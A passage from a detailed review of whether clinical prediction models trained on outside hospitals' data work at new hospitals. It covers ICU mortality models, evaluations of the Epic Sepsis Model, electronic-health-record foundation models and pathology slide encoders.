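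However, chance could account for much of the difference that remained, because Singh and colleagues took its absolute value, which can't be negative. Suppose that 7% of 5,000 test patients die, that a fifth of those who die belong to the minority group, and that a model misses a quarter of the deaths in each group. The true difference would be zero, but the measured difference would typically be about 0.04, because there are only 70 deaths in the smaller group. With 1,631 patients, it would typically be about 0.07. They do report differences significantly above zero for two pairs of regions, but they tested this on 100 overlapping samples of the same patients, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Their study therefore can't rule out a racial gap or measure one precisely.

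### How many local patients outside data can replace

Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018), in *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, reached a more optimistic conclusion from eICU. They trained one model to predict death, using half of 46 hospitals, and tested it on the other half. Its AUROC was 0.854 in internal validation, and its scores at the new hospitals were spread around that figure, from 0.688 to 0.933. (Some hospitals had only about 500 stays, so part of this spread is chance.)

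Johnson and colleagues also compared this model with local ones. At hospital 73, the outside model scored 0.849, while a model trained on 2,400 of the hospital's own patients scored 0.796. Hospital 73 is a favourable case for outside data, because at a death rate of 1.9% those 2,400 patients would include only about 46 deaths. However, the researchers found a similar pattern at two other hospitals.

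The value of outside data depends on the target. Londschien and colleagues measured it by asking how many local patients a hospital would need to train a model as good as one trained on outside data. For five of their nine databases, it would need roughly 1,500 to 15,000. Once a hospital had about 10,000 to 50,000 patients of its own, the outside data added nothing. For a Chinese children's hospital, outside data from hundreds of thousands of patients, most of them adults, were worth only about 100 local patients for predicting blood creatinine or lactate levels.

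Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, found that outside data stopped helping much sooner. They trained models to predict deaths in a Dresden hospital's ICU, with and without 55,832 additional records from Boston.

| Type of model | Dresden patients needed before the Boston records stopped helping |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 500 |
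| Explainable boosting machine (adds up a separate curve for each feature) | 1,250 |
| XGBoost (many decision trees that combine features) | 4,250 |

More flexible models needed more local patients before they could do without Boston's data. These thresholds may be lower than those of Londschien and colleagues because the two teams used the outside data differently. Bohlen and colleagues mixed the Boston and Dresden records, so even with 1,250 Dresden patients, 98% of the training data came from Boston. Londschien and colleagues first trained a model on the outside data and then adjusted it to local patients, which gives the local data more influence. They also had more than one outside source.

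One feature, the oxygen level in the air patients breathed, shows why Boston's data could mislead a model. Staff in Dresden probably recorded 21%, the level in ordinary air, for patients who weren't on a ventilator. The average recorded level was 31% in Dresden and 55% in Boston. Models trained in Boston associated a lower oxygen level with a higher risk of death, while models trained in Dresden learned the reverse. As with the lactate test, more records from Boston wouldn't correct this.

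Sometimes the outcome a model predicts depends on the hospital. *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* tested models, trained on a multi-hospital database, that predict whether a child in hospital will need intensive care. They had done very well on other data from many hospitals but did much worse at a single new one. Models trained at that hospital with the same method did very well. The researchers' explanation is that a child's move to intensive care depends partly on free beds, nursing capacity and local rules. A model can't learn one hospital's admission rules from other hospitals' patients, however many there are.

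### Choosing which hospital to add

If similarity matters, a hospital that wants more training data should choose its partners carefully. Shen and colleagues try to say when adding a source makes the training data less like the target. They measure the difference between two populations by an *f-divergence*, written δ here, which is zero when the populations are identical. Let δ(old) be the divergence between the existing training data and the target, δ(added) that of the new source, and δ(new) that of the enlarged training data. The new source makes up a share *w* of the enlarged data. Their lemma is:

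if δ(added) − *c*/*w* ≥ δ(new), then δ(new) ≥ δ(old)

If the new source is far enough from the target compared with the enlarged data, adding it has left the training data no closer to the target, and may have moved it farther away. The correction *c* is needed because sources can cancel out each other's differences. For example, one hospital may have too many old patients and another too many young ones, but together they have about the right mix of ages. *c* is the average divergence of all the sources, weighted by size, minus the divergence of the mixture.

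The proof uses the fact that a mixture's f-divergence is never greater than the weighted average of its parts' f-divergences. Applying this to the old data gives *w* δ(added) + (1 − *w*) δ(old) ≤ δ(new) + *c*. Multiplying the lemma's condition by *w* gives *w* δ(added) − *c* ≥ *w* δ(new). Together, these inequalities imply (1 − *w*) δ(old) ≤ (1 − *w*) δ(new), and dividing by 1 − *w* gives the result, δ(old) ≤ δ(new).

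Suppose the old data come from one source with a divergence of 0.10, and a hospital adds an equal amount of data from a source with a divergence of 0.40. The average of the two divergences is 0.25. If the mixture's divergence is 0.20, then *c* is 0.05 and *c*/*w* is 0.10. The condition holds because 0.40 − 0.10 is more than 0.20, and the divergence has doubled from 0.10 to 0.20. If the two sources cancel out more and the mixture's divergence is only 0.05, then *c*/*w* is 0.40 and the condition fails.

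The lemma is of limited practical use. Its condition includes δ(new), so a hospital must already know how far the enlarged data are from the target. With only one existing source, as in the example, the condition just restates the conclusion. A greater divergence also doesn't always mean a worse model. When a hospital starts with its own patients, almost any outside data will increase the divergence, but the extra patients may reduce the sampling error enough to outweigh that increase.

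Shen and colleagues trained models to predict death at 12 eICU hospitals, using 1,500 stays from each, and then added a second hospital's data. Adding data from hospital 443 raised the AUROC at hospital 243 by 0.08 but lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01.

To predict which hospitals would help, they trained a classifier to tell two hospitals' patients apart, much as Ben-David and colleagues did to estimate their divergence. The similarity score is the average probability the classifier gives that a patient from the possible source hospital came from there. The score is near 0.5 when the hospitals are hard to tell apart and near 1 when they are easy to tell apart.

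This score had a correlation of −0.30 with the change in AUROC when a model trained at one hospital moved to another. It was the best of the measures tested, but it accounted for only about 9% of the variation. Including patients' outcomes as well as their measurements made almost no difference. Differences in the hospitals' age, sex and race distributions, or in the death rates of these groups, did not correlate significantly with the change. Similarity in recorded patient data would therefore have given a hospital little help in choosing a partner.

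The score worked better in two tests of choosing which hospitals to add. At hospital 199, a model trained only on local data had an AUROC of 0.842. Adding data from the three hospitals with the most similar patients raised it to 0.855, while adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. Adding a mixture of data from all the hospitals left it at 0.842. The three most similar hospitals also gave the best result at hospital 443, although even the three least similar slightly improved one type of neural network there.

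But by this score, the same three hospitals were the most similar to both targets. The least similar hospitals were also nearly the same, and both times they included hospital 73, which had very few deaths. The score may therefore have separated generally useful sources from poor ones, without finding a good match for each target. Testing this would require targets that the score matches with different hospitals.

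The choice of hospitals also affected groups of patients differently. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised the accuracy for the worst-served group at hospital 443 from 0.583 to 0.833, but lowered it at hospital 199 from 0.750 to 0.500, even though the overall AUROC there improved. Shen and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to small samples. Each test set had only 400 patients, so some groups may have contained very few.

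## A sepsis alarm sold to many hospitals

Rockenschaub and colleagues built their sepsis models for research. Hundreds of US hospitals use a commercial one, the Epic Sepsis Model, which comes with Epic Systems' electronic records software. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic developed it on 405,000 patient encounters (hospital stays or emergency visits) from three health care organisations.

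The first version, released in 2018, is a logistic regression. Its inputs include demographics, existing illnesses, vital signs, blood tests, medications and procedures. Every 15 or 20 minutes it gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 for the risk of sepsis, and staff get an alert when the score reaches a cut-off the hospital chose. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

### A thousand patients at Michigan

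*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model at Michigan Medicine, which had supplied none of the training data. Of 38,455 hospitalizations, 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63. At a cut-off of 6, within Epic's suggested range of 5 to 8, it flagged 18% of all patients but only 33% of those with sepsis. Of the flagged patients, 12% had sepsis.

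Out of every 1,000 hospitalizations, about 66 involved sepsis. The alarm went off in 181, of which 22 involved sepsis and 159 were false alarms. It missed the other 44 sepsis cases. On a ward that admits 1,000 patients a year, the alarm would flag three or four patients a week, and one of the flagged patients would have sepsis every two or three weeks.

Even a correct alarm is of little use if doctors are already treating the patient. Only 183 of the flagged patients, about one in 38, had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time.

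Epic replied that the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up without the tuning a hospital should do first. It said the cut-off was low and suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that doctors and nurses on a ward would need a higher one. It also pointed out that the alarm would probably have found those 183 patients, whom staff might otherwise have missed.

A higher cut-off would reduce the false alarms, as Epic says, but the alarm would then miss more than 44 patients per 1,000. The AUROC would still be 0.63, because it doesn't depend on the cut-off.

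An alarm that ranks patients poorly could still save some of them. Cull and colleagues found that the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after one health system introduced alerts based on the model. However, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues warn in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) that the alerts may also have led staff to diagnose more mild cases, which would lower the death rate even if the alerts prevented no deaths.

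### What counted as sepsis

Epic took its training labels from billing codes and set the onset of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Michigan researcher Karandeep Singh objects that departments and hospitals bill differently and that clinicians miss some cases. His team used a definition closer to those of two federal agencies. Singh adds that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, because the two sides only disagree about what sepsis is and when it begins.

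The Michigan test therefore changed the patients, the definition of sepsis and the timing at once. Dutta and colleagues show how much the definition alone can matter. They tested a newer version of the model on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, using three common definitions.

| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 (hospital quality reporting) | 1.2% | 0.94 |
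| Sepsis-3 (clinical research) | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event (public health surveillance) | 2.0% | 0.85 |

The AUROC varied by 0.09 even though the model and the patients were the same. At Michigan, the AUROC was 0.63, which was 0.13 to 0.20 lower than Epic's range of 0.76 to 0.83. Cull and colleagues identified sepsis by billing codes, as Epic had, and measured an AUROC of 0.83 for the first version of the model, the top of Epic's range.

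### Alarms that follow the doctors' orders

The first version also used antibiotic orders as an input. Like the lactate tests in the city hospital example, these orders are a sign that a doctor is already worried.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) used 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations to test how much the model relied on doctors' suspicion of sepsis. They took each patient's highest score up to a cutoff time and varied the cutoff.

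| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis patients flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first order that suggested suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The orders in the last row are for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. About 5% of all the patients had sepsis, so an alarm before the doctors acted did not help predict who would get it. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the sepsis criteria. A test that counts every score before onset therefore includes many scores recorded after doctors already suspected sepsis.

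The model's use of orders explains only part of the last drop, because less information of any kind is available earlier in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, a loss of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. The way they scored patients may also have lowered both models' results. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours, while the other patients stayed for a median of 86 hours and had more time to reach a high score.

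More varied training data might not have removed this shortcut. A metal token on an X-ray identifies one hospital, but doctors at most hospitals order blood cultures when they suspect sepsis. The link between these orders and sepsis would therefore hold in almost any mixture of sources, and the model could pass an external validation by relying on it. At Michigan, when the evaluation counted scores until discharge, the AUROC was higher than any Epic had reported.

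### One alarm in nine hospitals

The model's accuracy also varies with the patients a hospital treats. Lyons and colleagues tested the first version on more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals in one network. It did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists the AUROC for each hospital. It was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 at two where fewer than 5% did.

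These differences don't prove that Epic's training data were too narrow, because very sick patients may be hard for any model to rank. Dutta and colleagues tested a version trained on patients from their own health system, and its AUROC under Sepsis-3 still fell from 0.89 overall to 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department.

Patel and colleagues pooled the published evaluations of the first version and got an AUROC of 0.65. That average reflects less independent evidence than 11 sites would suggest, because nine of them are the hospitals in Lyons's network and the other two entries are the Michigan studies, which cover overlapping periods.

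A hospital's own patients can also change. Michigan paused the alarm in April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses reported too many alerts. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) point out in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* that the model may have become less accurate, but that accurate alerts can also overwhelm a ward full of very sick people.

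### A version that hospitals can train

Epic released a second version in 2022. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports, from company documents, that Epic now recommended training the model on a hospital's own data before use. Epic advises using at least 35,000 encounters for this training. The new model combines many decision trees and relies less on antibiotic orders. Its labels follow a more widely accepted definition of onset, Sepsis-3, which requires organ dysfunction around the time of a suspected infection.

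*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 encounters in four health systems, all of which had trained it locally. To compare the health systems, the researchers chose a cut-off for each one at which the model caught 60% of the sepsis patients.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
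|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |

These scores look far better than the 0.63 of 2021, but they include emergency patients who went home after a few hours. Such patients rarely have sepsis and are easy to rank low. The fairer comparison is with the first version, which ran silently on the same patients and had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84. The second version did better at every site. (It had an advantage, since the researchers judged both versions by the definition that Epic had used to train the second.)

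The staff's workload didn't improve as much. At Michigan, 1,000 encounters would produce about 25 correct alarms and 160 false ones, close to the numbers from 2021, though that study covered only admitted patients. These figures leave out 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, because the model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. Counting those cases as missed would lower the share the alarm caught from 60% to 42%, but it could hardly have given much warning for patients who met the criteria within an hour of arriving.

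If every high score counted as a separate alert, the four health systems would have had to check even more alerts, between 21 and 35 for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the total but doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

The second version seems to depend less on the doctors' suspicion. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUROC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03.

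Dutta and colleagues also report no significant loss of performance when they count only scores from before treatment, but their evidence is weaker. Under Sepsis-3, they had already set the onset at the first culture or antibiotic order, so ignoring later scores could make little difference. When they instead ignored scores after the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Some of that drop may come from a change in which patients the test included, because the AUPRC rose at the same time, as it would if sepsis were more common among them.

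The new labels still depend on what doctors do. Sepsis-3, as these studies applied it, requires a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treats doesn't count as a case.

### What local training added

Wong, Currey and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement came from local training, because none of their four health systems tested the model without it. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) did test it without local training, in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. They ran the second version as Epic supplied it on 31,951 hospitalizations at Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals around Boston.

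| Second version | AUROC | Flagged patients with sepsis, at about 60% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Epic's own tests, at the three health systems that supplied its data | 0.84–0.88 | 14–20% |
| Tufts, without local training | 0.86 | 14.5% |
| Mass General Brigham, trained on about 250,000 local encounters | 0.89 | 20% |

Without local training, the model did as well at Tufts as in Epic's own tests, although its development data again came from only three health systems. Local training therefore had no visible drop in performance to correct. The locally trained model scored 0.03 higher, but it was tested on different patients, so even that small gain is uncertain.

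The two studies appear to have used different methods to calculate another pair of figures, which suggest a much larger benefit. When each score was judged separately, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62 at Tufts and 0.84 at Mass General Brigham. Tuttle and colleagues calculated it for each hour of the stay and averaged the results, while Dutta and colleagues appear to have pooled all hours. At Tufts, 72% of the sepsis cases began in the first 12 hours, and high scores were most common just after arrival. Pooling the hours therefore raises the AUROC of a model that gives new arrivals higher scores, even if those scores don't distinguish the patients who will develop sepsis from the rest.

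The original alarm's failure is thus weak evidence against narrow training data. Epic changed the labels, the inputs and the type of model between the two versions, and any of these changes could explain the improvement, even if adding more hospitals did nothing. If billing codes don't match the definition of sepsis a hospital cares about, another 400,000 encounters labelled the same way won't help, whether they come from the same three organisations or from 30 others.

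Local data are more clearly useful for choosing the cut-off than for training the model. To catch 60% of sepsis patients, Michigan needed a cut-off of 14 and Emory needed 37, even though both had trained the model on their own patients. A hospital could measure the value of local training by running the second version with and without it on the same patients for a few months, without showing staff the alerts. More than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

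## Models pretrained on millions of health records

Each of the sepsis models learned a single prediction from patients with known outcomes. A *foundation model* learns in two stages. In the first, called *pretraining*, it learns general patterns from a very large amount of data without outcome labels. In the second, a hospital uses labelled cases to adapt it to a particular prediction. Some foundation models have been pretrained on the records of millions of patients, so they might need little or no data from a new hospital.

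### From a record to a sequence of codes

A health record consists largely of codes for diagnoses, drugs, procedures and test results. Sorted by date, these codes form a sequence, much like the words of a text. A short sequence might read "woman, aged 50 to 54, raised blood sugar, type 2 diabetes, metformin, six months pass, eye examination."

During pretraining, the model reads the sequence from the start and estimates the probability of every possible next code. Its penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the code that actually came next. If it gave metformin a 25% chance, the penalty is 1.39, and if it gave metformin 50%, the penalty is 0.69. Training reduces the average penalty over millions or billions of codes, so the model has to learn which diseases tend to follow one another and how doctors treat them. Nobody has to label anything, because the record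 itself supplies the answers. (Researchers also pretrain models on images of tissue without labels.)

The pretrained model can then summarise a patient's history as a list of several hundred numbers. To predict death in hospital, for example, researchers often feed these numbers into a logistic regression and train it on patients with known outcomes.

A new hospital's data can therefore enter training at two points. In *continued pretraining*, the model keeps predicting the next code, but in the new hospital's records. In the final step, it learns from the hospital's labelled cases to predict the outcome. Even a model that skips continued pretraining may have learned from thousands of local labels in the final step.

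### A Stanford model in Toronto and Boston

*A Multi-Center Study on the Adaptability of a Shared Foundation Model* (Guo, Fries and colleagues, 2023) took a model pretrained on records from 2.57 million patients at Stanford's hospitals for adults and children, and tested it at SickKids, a children's hospital in Toronto, and on the Boston database MIMIC-IV. The model predicted eight outcomes, including death, a long hospital stay and dangerously low blood sodium.

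For comparison, they pretrained models of the same design from scratch on local records from up to 1.6 million patients in Toronto and 290,000 in Boston. All the models in the table had a final step trained on local labelled cases. The figures are AUROCs averaged over the eight predictions.

| Local records used for pretraining | Toronto, from scratch | Toronto, starting from Stanford | Boston, from scratch | Boston, starting from Stanford |
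|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.880 | – | 0.828 |
| 0.1% | 0.794 | 0.879 | 0.762 | 0.828 |
| 1% | 0.837 | 0.876 | 0.815 | 0.830 |
| 10% | 0.875 | 0.887 | 0.836 | 0.838 |
| 20% | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.840 | 0.839 |
| 40% | 0.891 | 0.898 | 0.845 | 0.844 |
| All | 0.900 | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.848 |

Conventional models made of decision trees, trained on all the local labelled cases, scored 0.855 in Toronto and 0.807 in Boston. Without any local pretraining, the Stanford model scored about 0.02 higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. After continued pretraining on all the local records, its lead was about 0.04 and significant. Models pretrained only on those local records did just as well, so pretraining on Stanford patients gave no added benefit once all the local records were used.

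Guo, Fries and colleagues report that starting from the Stanford model reduced the local pretraining data needed by 60 to 90%. They counted the data as sufficient once the adapted model was no longer significantly worse than one pretrained on all the local records, which took 10% of the records in Toronto and 40% in Boston. This criterion is generous, because with 10% of Toronto's records the adapted model still scored 0.013 lower, and a model pretrained from scratch on 20% did slightly better than the adapted one. Starting from the Stanford model gave a large advantage only to a hospital with few records.

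The table also shows roughly how many local patients' records would be needed to match the Stanford data. In Toronto, the Stanford model without local pretraining falls between the local models pretrained on 10% and 20% of the records, or about 160,000 to 320,000 patients. In Boston, it falls between the models pretrained on 1% and 5%, or only about 3,000 to 15,000 patients. Part of the difference is due to the length of the Boston records, which are about ten times as long, with roughly 620 coded events per patient compared with 60 in Toronto.

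The reduction in labelled cases looks more impressive. After continued pretraining, the Stanford model scored 0.850 in Toronto and 0.798 in Boston with only 128 labelled patients, half of whom had the outcome. That is almost as good as the tree models trained on every labelled case. With the same 128 patients, the tree models scored 0.752 and 0.710.

However, the researchers used full-sized validation sets to choose the models' settings, so the hospitals would have needed more than 128 labels. Examples of rare outcomes are also hard to collect. Only 92 of the 37,960 Toronto inpatients developed dangerously low sodium, so finding 64 such children would take about 26,000 admissions.

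### A broader source or a larger one

Guo, Fries and colleagues also tested each local model in the other city. The Boston model averaged 0.851 across the eight predictions in Toronto, compared with 0.880 for the Stanford model. The Toronto model averaged 0.782 in Boston, compared with 0.828 for the Stanford model. The researchers conclude that pretraining on a larger and more diverse population makes a model more adaptable.

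The experiment can't separate the effect of more patients from the effect of a wider mix of ages. Stanford had more patients than either of the other sources, and it was also the only one with large numbers of both children and adults. Pretraining a model on 1.6 million Toronto children would have given it almost no records like those of Boston's adults, whose median age was 56.

A model pretrained in one city could remain worse than a local model even after further training on local records. When the researchers continued pretraining the Toronto model on all the Boston records, it scored 0.820, compared with 0.850 for a model trained without Toronto data. The Boston model, adapted to Toronto, also scored below the local one (0.886 against 0.900). This may be because an adapted model keeps its original list of codes and can't process any others.

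### Why hospitals must share codes

The Stanford model drops any code that is not on its list, so it lost 51% of the coded events in Toronto and 31% of those in Boston, even after both hospitals had converted their records to a common format. It still performed well, so many of the lost events probably mattered little for these eight predictions.

Without shared codes, a model can't transfer what it has learned. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of paracetamol, which may have one code in US data and hundreds of billing codes in Taiwan. A model treats these codes as unrelated symbols, so what it learns about paracetamol from Taiwanese patients is tied to codes that never appear in American records.

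The researchers' solution is *code alignment*, which translates local codes into one shared set. They use official conversion tables where these exist. For the remaining codes, a language model proposes the closest standard code with a confidence rating, and the researchers discard the low-confidence proposals. They then fill some of the remaining gaps by comparing the codes' written descriptions.

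Some parts of a record are easier to translate than others. In *Cross-continental generalizability of EHR foundation model*, Nicora, Negri and colleagues (2026) applied the same Stanford model to records from a hospital in Pavia, Italy. They could match 98% of the diagnosis codes, 75% of the procedures and 69% of the laboratory tests, but only 36% of the drugs.

The Stanford model, with a final step trained on Italian patients, explained 70.5% of the variation in the logarithm of patients' length of stay, compared with 68.5% for a model that only counted codes. Much of the explained variation came from differences between departments, since a simple model using age, sex, department and recent admissions explained 50%. Counting codes worked slightly better than the Stanford model within oncology and rehabilitation.

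### Taiwanese records for American patients

Sun and colleagues used their aligned codes to pretrain EHR-FM on records from over 3 million patients in Taiwan and 2 million in the United States. The model predicts 11 diseases a year in advance, including six cancers, heart failure and stroke.

They first measured how best to divide additional computing power between model size and training data. The ideal number of model parameters grew in proportion to computing power raised to the 0.34, and the ideal number of training codes in proportion to computing power raised to the 0.69. With ten times as much computing power, the ideal model is therefore about 2.2 times as large and trained on about 4.9 times as much data.

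Larger models did better in both countries. Increasing the model size from 160 million to 2.4 billion parameters raised the average AUROC from 0.901 to 0.922 on US patients. On Taiwanese patients the AUROC stayed at 0.95, but the share of cases detected at 99% specificity rose from 70.2% to 73.6%. Both results come from internal validation. The scores may also be too high. A model given only age and sex scored 0.837 for breast cancer in the US data, although the researchers say they matched patients with and without each disease by age and sex, which should have made both useless for prediction.

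Sun and colleagues also claim that records from another country are better for pretraining than duplicated records from a single source. They tested this with four versions of the smallest model. Each pretrained version processed about 6 billion codes, and they then trained all four on labelled data from US patients.

| Pretraining data | Average AUROC on US patients | Cases caught at 99% specificity |
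|---|---|---|
| None | 0.884 | 34.3% |
| 6 billion Taiwanese codes | 0.898 | 36.6% |
| 100 million US codes, repeated 60 times | 0.910 | 39.0% |
| 100 million US codes, repeated 30 times, and 3 billion Taiwanese codes | 0.912 | 40.2% |

Replacing half of the repetitions with Taiwanese records raised the AUROC by 0.002, with improvements in 10 of the 11 diseases. But almost any new data might do better than more repetition, because a model already trained on the same records 30 times gains little from another 30 passes and may start to memorise them.

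A hospital network deciding whether to add more of its own records or someone else's needs a different comparison, between adding new US records and adding new Taiwanese ones. For example, the researchers could have started with 50 million US codes and added either 50 million new US codes or 50 million Taiwanese ones.

The table suggests that the US records would help more than the Taiwanese ones. Pretraining on 6 billion different Taiwanese codes raised the AUROC by 0.014 compared with no pretraining. Pretraining on 100 million different US codes, repeated, raised it by 0.026, almost twice as much with a sixtieth as many different codes.

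The test on Stanford patients is better evidence that outside data can help. Sun and colleagues used a public benchmark of 6,739 patients to test predictions of six new diagnoses, such as lupus and pancreatic cancer. For each disease, the models were given 1 to 128 local examples of patients who had it and an equal number who did not. Even the smallest EHR-FM beat the Stanford model in nearly every comparison, although the Stanford model had been trained on 2.57 million patients from the same health system.

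Still, this doesn't show that variety was the reason. EHR-FM was trained on more patients, and the two models differ in design. The researchers also used only six of the benchmark's 15 tasks, the ones that predict new diagnoses, which are closest to what EHR-FM was built for.

### Pooling three American health systems

*Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (Burkhart, Solo and colleagues, 2026) compared pretraining on one health system's records with pretraining on several. It used 122,251 intensive care stays from the University of Chicago, Northwestern Medicine and the Boston database, all of which experts had converted to a common format. The models predicted 12 events after the first 24 hours, such as death or the need for a ventilator. The table gives average AUROCs.

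| | Trained on the same system | Trained on another system | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.764 | 0.687 | 0.776 |
| Decision trees | 0.793 | 0.715 | 0.795 |
| Pretrained model | 0.810 | 0.785 | 0.816 |

The pretrained model lost 0.025 when it moved to another system, compared with 0.079 for the decision trees. But the comparison may not be fair. The paper's description of its methods suggests that the pretrained model's final step always used labelled patients from the system where the researchers tested it. If so, only the pretrained model had local outcomes to learn from after each move.

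Pooling all three systems raised the pretrained model's AUROC by just 0.006. For Chicago, pooling provided more than five times as much data but raised AUROC by only 0.004. Burkhart and colleagues point out that a common format doesn't remove differences in patients, treatment or how often staff take measurements. The lactate tests at the city and rural hospitals could share a code and still mean different things.

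Hospitals that can't share records could use federated training, but here it lost roughly all of the improvement from pooling. In a version with shorter training, the better of two averaging methods scored 0.010 to 0.019 below the pooled model. It scored 0.001 above purely local models in Chicago and slightly below them at the other two sites.

A model trained at the other two systems generally did better than a local one until the local one had about 3,000 training examples. That number is within the range that Londschien and colleagues found for intensive care models without this kind of pretraining. The result also resembles the one for the stroke networks, where local scans helped most when the original training set was small. Pretraining may make a model easier to move to another system, but these results give little sign that it lets outside records replace a large local collection.

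### British volunteers and Danish patients

*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, a model that estimates when a person will develop each of more than 1,000 diseases. The researchers trained it on data from 402,799 volunteers in the UK Biobank, a large health study. They then tested it on 1.93 million Danes aged 50 to 80, without training it on any Danish data. Its average AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.69 for British volunteers in a similar test.

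The small drop is encouraging, particularly because the Danish data lacked the information on weight, smoking and alcohol that the model had for the British volunteers. But the researchers didn't train the same kind of model on Danish records, so we can't tell from the drop how much performance was lost in transfer.

Delphi-2M also relies on the part of a health record that is easiest to translate between countries. It uses broad diagnosis codes from an international system and only the first time a person receives each diagnosis. The researchers converted older Danish codes to this system and removed any that did not appear in the British data. Using only first diagnoses leaves out repeat illnesses, however. In Scientific American's *New AI Tool Predicts Which of 1,000 Diseases Someone May Develop*, the bioinformatics researcher Degui Zhi points out that the number of times someone has had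 an illness also matters.

The model also learned some peculiarities of the British data. Diagnoses came from hospitals, family doctors and the volunteers themselves, but not every source was available for every person. Hospital records supplied 93% of the septicaemia diagnoses, and the model predicted septicaemia at eight times the rate for people with any other hospital record as for people without one. The difference is partly real because people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker, but Shmatko and colleagues think it also partly reflects whose hospital records were available. Adding more volunteers with the same gaps in their records would reinforce the pattern.

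The volunteers also had to be alive when they joined, mostly between the ages of 40 and 70, so the data contain too few deaths at those ages. The Danish AUROC can't show whether this led the model to underestimate the risk of death, because it measures only how well the model ranks people by risk.

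## Cancer slide models trained on up to three million slides

Developers have pretrained models on as many as 3.1 million microscope slides of tissue. Unlike health records, slide images don't need a shared set of codes before a model can move between hospitals, but they do contain traces of the laboratory that produced them.

The laboratory cuts the tissue into thin slices, mounts them on glass and stains them, usually with haematoxylin and eosin, which turn cell nuclei purple and most other structures pink. A scanner then photographs the slide. The colours depend on the dyes and how the laboratory applies them, and scanners differ in their optics, resolution and image processing. In Camelyon, a public collection of Dutch lymph node slides, the tissue from Utrecht looks much more purple than the tissue from Nijmegen, as Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) show in *A distributional robustness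 margin for pathology foundation models*.

### A tissue image as a point in space

A scanned slide is too large to process at once, so software cuts it into small square tiles. The pretrained model, called an *encoder*, turns each tile into a list of numbers, often 1,000 or more, which are the coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions. Tiles with similar numbers lie close together, so a tile's nearest neighbours show which image features the encoder has learned to use.

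In the most common pretraining method, the encoder receives several crops of the same tile and learns to give them similar coordinates. This rewards the encoder for recognising the tissue the crops share, but they also share a stain and a scanner, so it can match them partly by those. Developers try to prevent this by randomly changing the colours of each crop.

As with health records, the final step is to train a small classifier on labelled cases. If the slide model represents tiles from the same hospital similarly whatever the disease, the classifier can use the hospital as a shortcut, as the chest X-ray models did. analytica-world's *Hospital "Fingerprint" Helps AI Identify Misdiagnoses in Cancer Tissue* describes a model that classified a clearly malignant sample as healthy because almost all the samples from that hospital had been healthy.

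*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) plots the points that the encoder Phikon-v2 assigned to Camelyon tiles from five hospitals. Tiles from the three hospitals that used the same model of scanner formed a single cloud, while tiles from the other two, which each used a different scanner, formed separate clouds. Automatic clustering sorted the points into groups that had no relation to whether a tile contained cancer.

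### Hospitals are easier to recognise than cancers

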